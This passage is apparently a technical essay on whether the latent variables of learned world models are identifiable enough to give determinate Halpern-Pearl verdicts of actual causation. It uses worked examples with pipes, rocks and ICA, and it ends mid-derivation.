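# Identifiability of causal variables in learned latent world models, and what it means for verdicts of actual causation

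## World models, causal variables and actual causes

A world model is a learned predictor of how an agent's surroundings will change, usually given what the agent does next. Most current ones are latent world models, in which a neural network compresses each observation, such as a camera image, into a short list of numbers called latent variables and predicts how those numbers will change. Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and another event that it caused. For example, a claim of actual causation might be that a robot's arm broke this vase this morning, as opposed to the general claim that robot arms tend to break vases.

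Identifiability matters to actual causation when someone uses an agent's learned world model to decide whether the agent caused an outcome. The standard formal definitions of actual causation give a verdict only relative to a model, and the verdict can change with the model's variables. A lawyer or scientist who builds a model chooses its variables and can defend the choice. In a latent world model, training produces the variables, and a second run on the same data may produce different ones that predict just as well. It is then unclear whether "the agent's action caused this" holds in every model that fits the evidence or only in the one that was trained. Researchers in causal representation learning have worked out many conditions under which learned latents match the world's causal variables, but no published work appears to apply those results to verdicts of actual causation.

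### Measuring what an agent caused

AI safety researchers need such verdicts when they try to penalise agents for side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract from an agent's reward a penalty for how far the current state is from a baseline state. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also covers changes the agent did not cause. In their sushi environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to knock the dish off the belt. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline removes that incentive. But an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt then has a reason to put it back, because the vase breaks in the world without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore use as their baseline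 the state that would have followed had the agent skipped only its latest action.

In these toy environments, the designers chose the variables, such as the vase and the belt. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposes measuring impact over billions of variables, but people still choose them. *Low impact agency* (2023) recommends that the agent use its own world model to work out the predictable impact of its actions, which makes the learned latents the variables. Harm can also be defined over learned variables. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the causal harm of a decision with respect to the AI's internal model, building on a proposal by Beckers and colleagues that a decision harms a person exactly when it is a cause of harm. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) suggests searching a trained agent's behaviour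 for undesirable actual causes, such as "I caused injury to this person".

### Latent world models

*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists the usual parts of a world model. An encoder turns observations into latents, and a dynamics model predicts the next latents from the current ones and an action. Many systems add a reward predictor, and some add a decoder, which turns latents back into observations so that people can see a predicted future. MuZero, DeepMind's system for Go, chess and Atari games, has no decoder.

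Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small example without a decoder. Its encoder has about 5 million parameters and its predictor about 10 million, and both learn together from recorded video and actions, with no rewards or labels. With x for an observation, a for an action and ẑ for the learned latents, the model is

ẑₜ = enc(xₜ), and ẑₜ₊₁ ≈ pred(ẑₜ, aₜ).

Training minimises the squared prediction error plus a second term that pushes the latents, taken over many images, towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. Without this second term, the encoder could predict perfectly by mapping every image to the same point. To plan, the system encodes an image of the goal, predicts the results of many action sequences, and picks a sequence whose final latents are close to the goal's.

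Now write z for the variables that really make up the scene. In Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a target, these would be the block's position and angle and the pusher's position. An unknown mixing function g turns them into pixels: x = g(z). The encoder receives only x, so its output is

ẑ = enc(g(z)) = h(z),

where h is the encoder applied after the mixing function. If h sends each true variable to a latent of its own, the latents are the causal variables under other names. If h blends them, no single latent is "the position of the block". Nothing in the training objective mentions blocks or pushers, so nothing in it asks for the unblended kind. Maes and colleagues did find that simple probes can read physical quantities off the latents, which shows that the information is in there somewhere. It does not show that each quantity has a latent to itself. Kori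 and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, make the same point about Dreamer, a well-known family of world models: its learned states need not have any explicit causal interpretation.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, have tried to separate, inside such models, what the agent changed from what would have changed anyway. They added gravity to Push-T so that the block slides by itself. LeWorldModel's planning success fell from 94% on the ordinary task to 32% on the sliding one, and stood at 30% after they retrained it with 30% of the frames showing no action at all. They put the trouble down to the training target, which lumps both kinds of change together. Their remedy defines the world effect as the expected change in the latents under a null action, and the action effect as whatever is left:

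action effect = ẑₜ₊₁ − E[ẑₜ₊₁ | history, null action].

Training with this split raised LeWorldModel's planning success by an average of 13.1 percentage points on three such tasks. The split is less useful for judging what the agent caused, partly because the result is a list of changes in unnamed latents, and partly because the formula compares one real transition with an average. If the agent does nothing and a random gust moves the block, the formula returns the gust's effect as the "action effect", when the right answer is zero.

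### Structural causal models and counterfactuals

To get the gust right one needs a richer kind of model. A structural causal model consists of variables, one equation per variable, and background noise terms. Take a block on a table, with P for the agent's push, U for the gust and D for how far the block moves, all in centimetres:

D = P + U.

The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language. Setting P changes D, but moving the block by hand does not change P. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. The context is the set of values that the noise terms took in the case at hand. In a model without causal loops, the context and the equations together determine the value of every variable.

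A counterfactual about a particular case takes three steps. Suppose the agent pushed by 1 and the block moved by 3.

1. Infer the context from what happened. Here U = 3 − 1 = 2.
2. Change the action. Set P = 0.
3. Predict with the inferred context. D = 0 + 2 = 2.

Without the push, the block would have moved 2 centimetres, so the push made a difference of 1 centimetre. If gusts average zero, a comparison with an average null action would have attributed all 3 centimetres to the agent. The two results differ because of the inference in step 1, usually called abduction. This is also why *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) distinguishes structural causal models from causal graphical models. Both give the distribution of outcomes after an intervention, but only a structural causal model yields counterfactuals, because computing a counterfactual requires fixing the values of the noise.

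In practice, world models often skip the abduction. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies models that generate video of what a car's camera would have recorded under a different manoeuvre, a question that arises in incident analysis and liability assessment. The usual procedure feeds the model the shared history H and the alternative action a′, and samples from p(Y | H, a′), where Y is the resulting video. The counterfactual distribution, p(Yₐ′ | H, F⁺), also conditions on F⁺, the footage of what actually happened next. In one of the paper's cases, a red car comes out of a side street after the shared history ends. The model's input contains no information about that car, so the model generates a plausible video without it.

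A driving simulator can rerun the same world under another action, so a model's prediction can be compared with what would have happened. In one such test, the direct predictions of both models failed to match the rerun. Copying the recorded evidence into the new camera view, and having the frozen model fill in only what the recording did not show, removed much of the mismatch. The test covers about a second, during which the other road users behave as they did before, so the inferred context is mostly where things were. Over longer periods other drivers react, and one would also have to infer how these particular drivers would have reacted.

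### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

The simplest test of actual causation, which courts use widely, is but-for dependence. A candidate counts as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred had the candidate been different. The test fails in cases of preemption, where the cause prevents a backup from producing the same outcome. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw fails the but-for test, even though almost everyone considers it a cause.

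Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition to handle such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it into the version used from here on. Given a structural causal model and a context, the event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
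- **AC2.** There is an alternative value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that φ fails to occur when one sets X to x′ while holding every variable in W at its actual value.
- **AC3.** X is minimal. (X may be a group of variables, and no smaller part of the group satisfies AC1 and AC2.)

AC2 is the main condition in the definition. When W, the set of variables held fixed, is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause counts as an actual cause. AC2 also lets us hold other variables fixed while changing the candidate cause. Halpern allows them to be fixed only at their actual values, whereas earlier versions also allowed values they never took.

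In the rock-throwing example, ST and BT represent whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether each one's rock hits the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. Suzy's rock hits if she throws (SH = ST). Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's has not hit. The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

| Case | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
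| Suzy does not throw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Suzy does not throw, BH held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy does not throw | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Billy's rock missed, so AC2 allows BH to be held at 0. With BH fixed at 0, the bottle stays intact if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still hits whichever other variables are held at their actual values, and the bottle shatters even if Billy doesn't throw. The pair "Suzy threw and Billy threw" also satisfies AC2, but AC3 excludes it because Suzy's throw satisfies AC2 on its own.

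All of this depends on BH being in the model. If we drop the two "hits" variables and keep only the equation that the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws, the model is still accurate about who can break the bottle, but Suzy and Billy play identical roles in it. No definition that uses only the model can then distinguish them. Under the modified definition, only the pair of throws is a cause, while under the 2005 version each throw is. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) conclude in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that preemption cases in general need a variable whose value differs according to which candidate was the actual cause, such as the side from which a bullet entered the body in their courtroom example.

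Representing the same fact with different variables can change a verdict, as can leaving a fact out, and for learned latents the choice of variables is the more worrying problem. In an example Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, an engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on and the train arrives. If one variable represents which track the train took, flipping the switch did not cause the arrival, because the train arrives on either track. If two variables, "the train went left" and "the train went right", replace that one, the flip becomes a cause. This is because if we hold "went left" at its actual value, false, and undo the flip, the train goes down neither track and does not arrive. Halpern blocks this verdict by ranking situations by how normal they are, since a train taking neither track is less normal than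 what happened. That seems reasonable, but the modeller then has to supply the ranking as well.

Verdicts of actual causation depend on the choice of model. In *Causes and Explanations* (2008), Halpern and Pearl write that two closely related models can give opposite verdicts and call this "a feature of our model, not a bug", because it moves the argument to which model better represents the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the world determines the equations once someone has chosen the variables, but that the choice of variables is partly subjective, and so are judgments of actual causation. Philosophers and machine learning researchers still dispute whether there is a single correct set of variables. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2018) shows that adding variables one after another, while preserving every relation already in the model, can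 flip a verdict between yes and no infinitely often. Under suitable normality assumptions, the verdict can change only from yes to no, and then it stays no.

This is tolerable in court, because each side can challenge the other's choice of variables. With a latent world model, there is nobody to question about that choice. The only substitute would be a guarantee that training on this kind of evidence produces the right variables, or close approximations of them.

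### Identifiability up to an equivalence class

Such a guarantee depends on identifiability, which means that all models that fit the evidence and meet the stated assumptions agree, up to a stated ambiguity. For world models, Kori and Russo describe strong identifiability as the requirement that two models that produce the same distribution of observable data must be the same model. They consider this rarely the right target. For example, two models of a table with a red and a blue block may store the blocks in opposite slots, yet yield the same predictions and decisions once the actions are relabelled to match. A weaker requirement uses an equivalence relation ~, which specifies the differences to ignore, and asks only that models with the same distribution of observable data be equivalent under ~. Models that the evidence and assumptions do not distinguish form an equivalence class.

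Whether a difference between two models matters depends on what they are for. Suppose one model stores people's height in inches and another stores it in feet. In the first, a man 78 inches tall hits his head on a beam 72 inches high. In the second, he is 6.5 feet tall and the beam is 6 feet high. His height is a cause of the bump in both models. Every intervention on one height variable translates into an intervention on the other, so the choice of units doesn't affect what causes what.

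Now suppose the true variables are height and weight, and a learned model stores their sum and their difference instead, with both quantities in standardised units:

s = height + weight, d = height − weight.

The learned model retains all the information, since weight = (s − d)/2, and it can predict everything that a model with separate heights and weights can. Suppose a man with height 3 and weight 3 steps into a lift whose alarm sounds when the weight exceeds 2. In the true model, his weight, not his height, caused the alarm. In the learned model, s = 6 and d = 0. Lowering s to 4 while holding d at 0 reduces the implied weight to 2 and keeps the alarm silent, so s = 6 is a but-for cause. But this intervention makes the man shorter as well as lighter. A researcher who labels s "height" because it rises with people's height will wrongly report that the man's height caused the alarm.

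This ambiguity particularly affects AC2, which relies on changing one variable while holding others fixed. When d is held fixed, height and weight can still change, but only together. An ambiguity that does not affect prediction can therefore make a verdict unreliable. A verdict is determinate only if it is the same under every model in the equivalence class.

Agreement on past data is poor evidence that a model will be right about interventions. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the ink's hue tracked the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited single digits to break the link between hue and shape, the networks disagreed with the shape-based labels on 26% of the edits. More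 data of the same kind would not have helped. The researchers prove more generally that if some configurations never occur in the observations, no learner that only observes can rule out such disagreements.

Their own method uses interventions instead. It keeps a set of candidate models together with their contexts, runs an intervention on which the candidates make different predictions, and discards those that were wrong. It stops when no permitted intervention up to a cost limit would distinguish the remaining candidates, which can be checked without knowing which of them is true. This took 13.6 interventions per image on average. The remaining candidates are then guaranteed to match the true system on every such intervention, but only if the true model was among the original candidates. Where a network bypassed an internal unit on which every candidate relied, certificates covering that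 unit could be invalid without any indication, and twenty random extra interventions refuted 69% of them. With a latent world model, it is hard to know even which variables the candidates should contain.

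## When a verdict of actual causation is determinate

Two latent world models trained on the same recordings may have no latent variables in common. To check whether they agree that an agent's action caused an outcome, we have to describe the action and the outcome in terms that apply to both models. The action, A, is part of the recordings. The outcome, Y, must be something we can determine from the observations, such as whether a vase is broken in the last frame. The verdict on whether A caused Y is determinate, relative to some evidence and assumptions, if Halpern's definition gives the same answer, yes or no, in every model that fits the evidence and meets the assumptions.

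This is a special case of a standard definition. Pearl, in *Causal inference in statistics*, calls a quantity Q identifiable, given a set of assumptions, if any two models M₁ and M₂ that satisfy the assumptions also satisfy

P(M₁) = P(M₂) ⇒ Q(M₁) = Q(M₂),

where P(M) is the distribution of the data that model M generates. Q is usually a number, such as the average effect of a drug, but it can just as well be the yes or no of a causal verdict. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, study a much stronger property, which requires all the models that meet the assumptions to agree on every counterfactual statement at once. The models they compare all have the same variables. Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, compares models with different variables, and counts two of them as equivalent when they agree on the essential causal information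 about the variables they share. For example, a model with the single equation E = C is equivalent, as far as C and E go, to one in which E = D and D = C. For a verdict about an agent, the shared variables are A and Y.

### Determinate, computable and true

A fully specified causal model yields an answer to any causal question stated in its variables, so a verdict can be easy to compute without being determinate. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) studies structural causal models whose equations are neural networks, and it illustrates a related problem with a casino. Every day the casino assigns winning chances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to its three slot machines. A data scientist suspects that the casino guesses which machine a customer will pick and gives that machine the 0.4 chance. In her model, customers win 40% of the time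 whether they choose the machine themselves or someone else picks one for them at random.

A much simpler model, in which every play wins with probability 0.4 whatever the customer's mood, makes the same predictions. For a customer who played machine 2, the data scientist's model gives a probability of 0.6 that they would have won on machine 0, and the simpler model gives 0.4. Both numbers can be computed, but no record of plays, free or assigned, provides evidence for one over the other. Xia and colleagues address this problem by assuming a causal diagram, which states which variables influence which and where hidden common causes may exist. Given a diagram and some data, their algorithm decides whether all the models that fit would give the same answer. Nobody has such a diagram for a latent world model, because nobody knows in advance what the latents will be.

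A determinate verdict can also be false. If the assumptions exclude the correct model, all the remaining models may give the same wrong answer, much as Khanzadeh and colleagues' certificates could fail when the true model was not among the candidates. Any verdict can be made determinate with strong enough assumptions. For example, if one assumes that the trained network has found exactly the right variables, the equivalence class has only one member, and everything that network implies becomes determinate. Calling a verdict determinate is therefore useful only if one also states the assumptions. Conversely, a correct verdict from the trained network can be indeterminate, because other networks that fit equally well may give the wrong answer.

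### Changes of variables that preserve a verdict

Kori and Russo say the right notion of identifiability for a world model is "the one that preserves the downstream reasoning task". They recommend the weakest equivalence that still preserves the prediction, intervention or decision of interest. For the latent state as a whole, they accept identification up to an invertible linear map plus a shift. They do not discuss actual causation. The argument below is derived from the definitions and is not a published result.

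Suppose first that the learned latents are the true variables in a different order and in different units. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes this as

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(Z*π(j)),

where Z* stands for the true variables, Z for the learned ones, π for the reordering, and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of one variable. This is component-wise recovery, and it never changes a verdict under Halpern's definition. The proof goes like this:

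1. An intervention on one true variable is also an intervention on one learned latent. Setting Z*π(j) to v amounts to setting Zⱼ to ψⱼ(v), and it leaves the equations of all the other latents alone.
2. The two models therefore stay translations of each other after any combination of interventions. To see this, go through the variables in causal order. Each equation receives translated inputs and returns a translated output, so the observations, and with them Y, come out the same.
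3. Every set W of true variables that one might hold fixed under AC2 has a counterpart among the latents, and the actual values translate as well, so a set that works in one model works in the other. AC1 and AC3 carry over because the same events happened in both models and smaller sets of variables correspond to smaller sets.

In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) build the same requirement into their definition of equivalent models. Two models are equivalent only if intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. In their illustration, one model records whether the i-th stone from the front of a row is standing, and the other records whether the i-th stone from the back has fallen. In a row of five, knocking over the second stone from the front means setting variable 2 to "not standing" in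 the first model and variable 4 to "fallen" in the second. The answer to which stone brought down which is the same in both models.

A much larger family of changes preserves but-for dependence. Let the action a and the context u determine the latent state, z = F(a, u), and let the observation be x = g(z). Now replace z with z′ = h(z), where h is any invertible function at all, including one that mixes every latent with every other. The new model computes z′ = h(F(a, u)) and then decodes it with g(h⁻¹(z′)). The h and its inverse cancel:

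g(h⁻¹(h(F(a, u)))) = g(F(a, u)).

The two models therefore give the same observation for each action, and hence the same outcome. If the vase would have survived without the agent's action in one model, it would also have survived in the other.

The argument requires the context to be the same in both models, but the noise terms can have different numerical values. Chen and Du prove that relabelling each variable's noise term one to one, and adjusting the term's distribution and the variable's equation to match, doesn't change the answer to any counterfactual question. For example, one model can measure a gust in centimetres of push and another in newtons without changing those answers. Uncertainty about what the gust was is a separate problem, so we take the context as given from here on.

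These facts imply that if the action is a but-for cause in one model, it is a cause in every invertible recoding of that model. If a different action would have led to exactly the same latent state, the action is not a cause in any recoding, because holding some latents at their actual values changes nothing when they would have had those values anyway. For an agent with two possible actions, the only case left open is the one where the other action would have changed the latent state but not the outcome.

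| What would have happened under the other action | Verdict across invertible recodings |
|---|---|
| The outcome would not have occurred | A cause in every model |
| Nothing in the latent state would have changed | Not a cause in any model |
| The latent state would have changed, but the outcome would still have occurred | Can differ between models |

Preemption falls in the last row.

### A backup that depends on the choice of latents

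Take an agent that opens a valve (A = 1), which lets water run through a main pipe into a basin. If the agent leaves the valve shut (A = 0), a backup pipe opens instead. Let P be the flow through the main pipe and B the flow through the backup pipe, in litres:

P := A + N₁
B := 1 − A + N₂
Y = 1 (the basin overflows) if P + B ≥ 0.5.

N₁ and N₂ are small disturbances in water pressure, independent and Gaussian with equal variance. Flows can be slightly negative, when a little water runs back up a pipe. A camera records a gauge on each pipe, so the image determines both P and B. On the morning in question, both disturbances were zero and the agent opened the valve.

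| Case | P | B | P + B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Valve shut | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Valve shut, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Opening the valve fails the but-for test, since the backup pipe would have filled the basin anyway. But the backup pipe was in fact dry, so AC2 allows B to be held at 0, and the basin then stays below the brim with the valve shut. The agent's action caused the overflow. (Halpern states his definition for variables with finitely many values, but its three conditions make sense for real numbers too.)

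Now suppose that a second network has learned these latents from the same images:

L₁ = (P + B)/√2, L₂ = (P − B)/√2.

Substituting the equations for P and B gives

L₁ = (1 + N₁ + N₂)/√2
L₂ = (2A − 1 + N₁ − N₂)/√2
Y = 1 if √2 L₁ ≥ 0.5.

A no longer appears in the equation for L₁, and Y depends only on L₁. The action therefore has no path to the outcome, so with these latents the agent did not cause the overflow, whatever one holds fixed.

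The second model passes every test that the first one passes. The noise in L₁ is still independent of the noise in L₂, because rotation does not change the joint distribution of two independent Gaussians with equal variance. (If the variances differ, one can rescale each flow until its noise has variance 1 and then rotate.) The two models assign the same probability to every image under either action. They also predict the same camera image for that morning had the valve been shut. A perfect simulator that could replay the morning under the other action, with the same disturbances, would confirm both models without resolving the disagreement between them. Beckers requires equivalent models to agree on which variables are causally upstream of which, so by his standard these models differ with respect to A and Y, but the evidence does not show which one to use.

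An agent trying to keep the basin from overflowing could plan equally well with either set of latents, since both give the same chance of overflow for each action. So an equivalence that is sufficient for planning, in Kori and Russo's sense, can be too coarse to decide what the agent caused.

The same thing happens at other angles. For an angle t between 0 and 90 degrees, let

L₁ = P cos t + B sin t, L₂ = P sin t − B cos t.

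At 0 degrees these are the two flows again, apart from a change of sign, and at 45 degrees they are the latents above. To apply AC2, express the total flow in the new latents:

P + B = (cos t + sin t) L₁ + (sin t − cos t) L₂.

With the valve open, L₁ = cos t and L₂ = sin t. With the valve shut, they would have been sin t and −cos t. Shutting the valve while holding L₂ at its actual value gives a total flow of

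(cos t + sin t) sin t + (sin t − cos t) sin t = 2 sin² t,

and holding L₁ instead gives 2 cos² t. Holding both latents or neither gives 1. The action is a cause if at least one of these totals is below 0.5.

| t | Total flow, L₂ held | Total flow, L₁ held | Did the action cause the overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| 15° | 0.13 | 1.87 | Yes |
| 30° | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| 45° | 1 | 1 | No |
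| 60° | 1.5 | 0.5 | No |
| 75° | 1.87 | 0.13 | Yes |
| 90° | 2 | 0 | Yes |

The answer is no from 30 to 60 degrees and yes at every other angle in the range. At 90 degrees the latents are the two flows in the opposite order, and the answer is yes, as it must be if reordering never changes a verdict. Training may not favor any angle, because an objective like LeWorldModel's treats all directions alike and so has the same value at every angle.

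Holding B at 0 means that the backup fails, which is the possibility we want to consider. Holding the difference P − B at its actual value of 1 while the total stays at 1 means that P is 1 and B is 0. This second intervention goes wrong because it turns the main pipe back on after the agent has left it shut, so the basin overflows.

The width of the range of angles that give a "no" depends on the threshold and on the version of the definition. The answer would be no from about 13 to 77 degrees if the basin overflowed at 0.1 litres, but only between about 44 and 46 degrees if it took 0.98 litres. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, which Halpern restates alongside his own, the action is a cause at every angle except exactly 45 degrees. This is because at any other angle there is some value of one latent, though not always its actual one, at which the valve determines whether the basin overflows.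 The verdict is still indeterminate under these versions, but a "no" is very unlikely.

Halpern and Hitchcock suggest handling uncertainty about the right causal model by assigning a probability to each candidate, which gives a probability that A was a cause. In the original example, this probability is two thirds if all angles from 0 to 90 degrees are treated as equally likely. That figure reflects the choice to weight the angles equally rather than anything about the basin, because every angle fits the data equally well and so no amount of data will change the probability.

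The ambiguity is greater if the assumptions allow every smooth invertible recoding, not only rotations. Every case in the last row of the earlier table is then indeterminate, provided that the latent state has at least two dimensions and the outcome fails in some state. Let p be the actual state, q the state that the other action would have produced, and r a state in which the outcome fails. A smooth recoding can move these three points to any three distinct positions. One recoding puts p at (0, 0), q at (1, 1) and r at (1, 0). Changing the action while holding the second latent at 0 then leads to r, so the action is a cause. Another recoding puts p at (0, 0) and q at (1, 0). These states differ in only one latent, so holding latents fixed can lead only to p or q. The outcome occurs in both, so the action is not a cause.

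Some methods fall between component-wise recovery and free mixing. They recover the variables in blocks, so that each learned block is an invertible function of one true block but may scramble the variables inside it. The invariance proof still works if one treats each block as a single variable and holds all of it fixed or none of it. If the main pipe's flow and temperature form one block and the backup pipe's flow and temperature form another, one can hold the backup block fixed and get the right answer. If P and B share a block, one can only hold both fixed or neither, and the basin overflows either way. Every model then gives the same verdict, that the action was not a cause, so the verdict is determinate, but it is wrong for a basin with a real backup pipe. Halpern and Hitchcock describe a similar loss in the rock-throwing example. If a modeller replaces "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's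 rock hits" with a single variable for whose rock hit, Suzy's throw stops being a cause, because the model cannot represent the case where neither rock hits.

### The objection that the rotated latents are unnatural

For the basin as described, it is reasonable to object that nobody would choose the 45-degree latents. People usually describe plumbing by the flow in each pipe, and "the flow in the main pipe minus the flow in the backup pipe" seems artificial.

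But the same equations fit a different basin, in which those latents are the natural ones. Suppose that a reservoir releases about one litre whatever the agent does, and the agent's lever moves a diverter that sends the water down one pipe or the other. The total flow and the diverter's position are then separate parts of the machine, each with its own disturbances, and together they determine the flow in each pipe. The agent chose which way the water went but did not cause the overflow, as in Hall's railway switch example, with water in place of the train. Someone who modelled this basin with P and B would wrongly conclude that the agent caused the overflow, because they would consider a case in which the litre of water goes down neither pipe.

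So neither set of latents is unnatural in itself. Which one is right depends on whether there is a backup or a diverter behind the wall, and the camera's images are the same in both cases. We could tell them apart by shutting the valve, plugging the backup pipe and watching the basin. The basin would stay low if there were a backup, but water would come out of the main pipe if there were a diverter. This would be an intervention on something other than the agent's action, and the recordings contain no such interventions.

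Published advice on choosing variables does not exclude either set. Halpern and Hitchcock rule out variables whose values are logically related, such as whether Martha says hello and whether she says hello loudly, since no intervention could make her say hello loudly without saying hello. The rotated latents pass this test, because every combination of their values corresponds to exactly one pair of flows. Gallow, in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, proposes a theory of causation whose verdicts stay the same when a modeller removes an inessential variable. But one cannot get from the pipe flows to the rotated latents by removing variables, so this stability does not decide between the two sets. The objection could still succeed if there were a general reason to think the world has one correct set of variables, but philosophers disagree about that.

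### Labels for the latents

Even component-wise recovery leaves the latents without names. This does not affect the verdict that the agent's action caused the overflow, because A and Y have the same meaning in every model, but it does affect any explanation of how the action caused it. If a network has learned the two flows in the opposite order and a researcher assumes that the first latent is the main pipe, the main pipe will seem to have been dry, and the researcher will wrongly report that the backup pipe flooded the basin.

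Matching latents to names requires labelled examples. Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, start from latents that already match the true variables up to order and rescaling. For each named concept, they fit a regression on all the latents, with a penalty that favours using few of them, and pick the latent with the largest weight. They prove that this finds the right latent with high probability, given enough labels, if the latents are not too strongly correlated. If two latents are perfectly correlated, no number of labels can distinguish them.

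In its simplest version, the guarantee from Fokkema and colleagues requires correlations below about 0.07. The two flows in the basin are far more strongly correlated than that, because the valve drives them in opposite directions. If the agent opens the valve half the time, the correlation is weak enough only when the disturbances have a standard deviation above 1.8 litres, which is more than the valve itself contributes. The requirement is a sufficient condition, and the method may well work when it isn't met. Fokkema and colleagues report good results with few labels, including on data where the latents were still partly mixed.

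Labels can also reveal that the latents are rotated. If predicting the main pipe's gauge reading requires both latents, then neither latent is the flow in that pipe. The same regression shows how to recover the flow from them. But whoever supplied the labels decided that the pipes were the right things to measure, and when there is a diverter behind the wall, that decision leads to the wrong verdict.

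## Why observations alone do not fix the variables

The rotated latents in the basin example fitted the recordings as well as the pipe flows did because the disturbances were Gaussian. For linear mixtures, the problem lies with the Gaussian distribution. But if the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, observations alone do not determine the variables behind them, whatever distribution those variables have.

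### Linear mixtures

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering hidden sources from mixtures of them, such as the voices of several speakers from several microphones in the same room. The basic version assumes that

x = As,

where s lists the sources, which are statistically independent, x lists the recordings, and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, illustrate it with two sources that are equally likely to take any value in a fixed range. Plotted against each other, the sources fill a square. Mixing turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point along the columns of A, so one can read the mixing off the plot.

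Most distributions have no such edges, and the general method uses the central limit theorem instead. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one looks for the combination of recordings that is least Gaussian. One measure of this is kurtosis, which is E[y⁴] − 3 for a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1, and which is zero for a Gaussian. If the two sources have variance 1 and q₁² + q₂² = 1, then

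kurt(q₁s₁ + q₂s₂) = q₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + q₂⁴ kurt(s₂).

A uniform source has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, while an equally weighted sum of two independent ones has −0.6. The excess kurtosis is furthest from zero when one of the weights is zero, leaving a single source. Choosing the weights that put it furthest from zero therefore recovers the sources up to their order, sign and scale, which is component-wise recovery.

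With Gaussian sources there is nothing to look for, because every combination has a kurtosis of zero. Their joint density is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation leaves it unchanged. If only one source is Gaussian, ICA still recovers all of them. If several are, it recovers the others and leaves the Gaussian ones mixed together. Statisticians have long had the same difficulty with factor analysis, which explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, point out that with Gaussian factors, infinitely many sets of factors have the same likelihood.

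### The Hyvärinen-Pajunen construction

Now suppose that the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, x = f(s). Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are then infinitely many solutions, and showed how to construct them. Their method generalises one that Darmois published in 1952. For two observations it has two steps:

1. Replace x₁ with its percentile, y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). This is uniform between 0 and 1.
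2. Replace x₂ with its percentile among cases with the same x₁, which is y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

Doctors do something like step 2 when they compare a child's weight with the weights of other children of the same height. At every height, 30% of children are below the 30th percentile for that height. A child's height therefore gives no information about this percentile, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. With more observations, we replace each new observation with its percentile among the cases that share all the earlier values.

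The results meet every requirement for sources, since they are independent and an invertible function turns them back into the observations. But they can be mixtures of the true sources. Suppose two pipes run into a tank, and their flows s₁ and s₂ are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 litre. One gauge shows the total, x₁ = s₁ + s₂, and another shows the second flow, x₂ = s₂. The probability that the total is below some value x, for x up to 1, is the area of a triangle, x²/2. Given the total, the second flow is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to that total. So when the total is at most 1 litre,

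y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)²/2, y₂ = s₂/(s₁ + s₂).

| First flow | Second flow | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

The first constructed source measures the total, and the second is the share that came through the second pipe. (Above 1 litre the formulas are different, but they still mix the two flows.) Changing either flow alone changes both constructed sources. Yet y₁ and y₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, exactly like the flows. A model that uses them as latents needs the decoder

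x₁ = √(2y₁), x₂ = y₂√(2y₁)

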